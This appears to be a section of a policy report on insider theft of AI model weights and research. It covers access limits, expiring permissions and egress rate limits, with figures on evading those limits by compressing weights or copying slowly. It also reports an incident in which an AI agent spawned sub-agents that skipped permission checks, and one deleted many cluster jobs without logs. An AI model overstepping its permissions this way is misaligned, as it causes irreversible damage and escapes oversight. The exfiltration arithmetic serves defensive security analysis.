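| EU Code of Practice | Only a voluntary way to show compliance | Background checks and strict limits on access to unreleased weights |
| SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | A published description of how they prevent unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights |
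| RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |

American power utilities are legally required to remove a former employee's access within 24 hours, but AI developers have no equivalent deadline unless they sell cloud services to the government and the rules for those services impose one.

Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks also give them a reason to be vague. If a developer wrote that it disables every departing employee's access within an hour, it could break the law by taking two. Anthropic argued when it announced its SB 53 framework that transparency rules should be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as best practice develops. This argument makes sense for safety tests, which change quickly, but it is weaker against a deadline for closing accounts, because other industries have had such deadlines for years.

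### Limits that apply from the first day

An employee who decides to leave can take whatever they have already copied, plus whatever they can still copy before their last credential stops working. Offboarding controls affect only the end of the time they have to copy files. Suppose someone decides to leave on June 1, gives notice on August 1 and departs on August 15. If the employer cuts off access at notice, that person has 61 days to copy files instead of 75. If the employer had instead limited them to 500 sensitive documents rather than 10,000, they could have taken at most 5% as many, whenever they started copying.

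Limits during employment could therefore have helped where offboarding came too late, as with Linwei Ding, who did nearly all of his copying at least eight months before he resigned.

**Need-to-know access** means that people can open only what their current work requires. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The limits would also cover "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are settings that control how a model learns), making this one of the few published plans that would restrict access to research knowledge as well as weights.

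Need-to-know access limits would probably have hindered Levandowski more than Ding. Levandowski had no routine need for the circuit-board drawings on the server he copied. Ding's job gave him authorised access to confidential material about Google's data centres, so even a strict rule would have left him able to steal a lot, though it could have kept him out of documents about Google's hardware that he did not need.

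**Expiring permissions** reduce the number of people who have access at any moment. If 200 engineers occasionally need the weights, a firm could give each of them access for eight hours at a time instead of permanently. If each engineer needs this twice in a 30-day month, an average of four or five have access at once. An engineer who decides to leave will usually have to make a new request to access the weights, which creates a dated record for the exit review.

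**Approval by a second person** means somebody else sees the request before access begins. It works best for unusual requests, such as Levandowski's, and less well when an engineer asks for the same access every week, because the approver has no reason to refuse. For the most sensitive material, the approver should come from outside the team, as in an exit review.

Many engineers never need to handle the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included tools that would let researchers run experiments on a model without direct access to its weights. This may be the best of these controls, because engineers would have no copy to take and nobody would have to recognise a suspicious request.

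### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are far larger than most other secrets, a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. Anthropic does this for the secure computing environments that hold its weights. Copying a model out should then take long enough for security staff to notice and block the transfer. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time. It also found that setting them up forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

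Transfer time is the size of the data divided by the speed limit. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 11.6 days to transfer, while a hundred megabytes of code or documents takes 100 seconds.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three terabytes of model weights | 3 TB | 35 days |
| One terabyte of model weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days |
| The folder on Xiaolang Zhang's laptop | 40 GB | 11 hours |
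| Levandowski's download from the design server | 9.7 GB | 2.7 hours |
| Code or documents | 100 MB | 100 seconds |
| A page of notes on a training method | 5 KB | 0.005 seconds |

The firm would have to lower the limit to 100 bytes per second for 100 megabytes of documents to also take 11.6 days to transfer. At that speed, sending a one-megabyte photograph would take almost three hours, and nobody could work. Engineers also keep code and documents on laptops and shared drives, where a limit around the weights doesn't apply.

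Limiting the rate of outgoing data is a good backup when a company is slow to revoke access. At one megabyte per second, a former employee whose session was left open could copy only 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, or less than 0.4% of a one-terabyte model, compared with 450 gigabytes at one gigabit per second. If the session also expired after an hour, the former employee would get almost nothing useful.

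An employee could still get around the limit by compressing the weights. Storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen loses some quality but cuts the transfer from 11.6 days to about 2.9. An employee could also spread the copying over a year, at 2.7 gigabytes a day. A firm should therefore track the total each person sends as well as the speed. An alert at a total of 50 gigabytes would flag this employee after about 18 days, when they had copied roughly 5% of the model.

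A thief may be able to reproduce some of what a model can do without its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each were 50 kilobytes, sending them all at one megabyte per second would take just over eight minutes. Anthropic tries to make such transcripts less useful by summarising the model's reasoning before users see it, but described these defences as "not yet highly robust".

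### People and systems outside the limits

These controls protect only the accounts and systems they cover, and an incident at Anthropic shows how access can fall outside them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 someone outside the company told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labeling firms had obtained an API key through a security flaw and were running models their work did not require. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of the tip, but it had been open for several weeks. The contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data.

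A fast response was not enough because the company didn't know there was anything to revoke. A contractor could likewise leave a vendor with a working key that isn't on anyone's offboarding list.

In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. ai.rud.is reports that the agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and that one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared, and it has no monitoring record to confirm what the agent was trying to do. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked this, but its later monitoring still did not cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters.

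This was apparently an accident and had nothing to do with a departure. But if an agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, it might have gone unnoticed, and a later exit review would have had no log of the agent's actions. The central records Anthropic aims to keep should reduce this risk if they cover everyone, including senior staff and the agents they run.

### The cost to research

The main objection to tightly compartmentalizing research is that it slows the work down. Researchers often make progress by learning what other teams have tried, and one who can't see a failed experiment may waste weeks repeating it. Waiting for permission is also frustrating, and good engineers can easily find jobs elsewhere. If strict security makes more of them leave, the firm will have more departures to manage.

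Anthropic replies, in part, that some controls cause little disruption. It uses its AI model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, and said in 2025 that its new review rules did not significantly reduce engineering speed. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, and it covers code review rather than restrictions on what researchers can read.

Anthropic has been more cautious about stricter measures. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype of how the company might work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic built it partly to find out how much these measures would reduce productivity. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built test environments and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolation soon. It has not published a figure for the lost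 productivity.

A rough calculation shows why the answer may differ between weights and ideas. Suppose compartments slow a firm's research by 5%, so that a year's progress takes about 19 days longer. A rival that stole all of a year's insights might save as much as a year. If the firm cares equally about its own delay and the rival's gain, the compartments are worthwhile if they reduce the annual chance of such a theft by more than about five percentage points. But one departing researcher might carry only a tenth of those insights. The compartments would then have to reduce the chance by about 50 percentage points, which seems unlikely.

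Restricting access to weights is much easier to justify, because most researchers can do their work with tools that never give them a copy. Developers therefore have good reason to put very strict limits on weights and chip designs, and moderate ones on experiment results. This gives less protection to the research ideas that a departing employee can most easily take.

Anthropic also argues that one developer can't carry the burden of safety alone, because if it stopped to add protections, less careful competitors would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for pausing development, where one company would carry the burden and the whole world would share the benefit. It is less convincing for preventing theft, because a developer that protects its own secrets gets much of the benefit itself. It therefore has a reason to limit what employees can copy even if its competitors don't.
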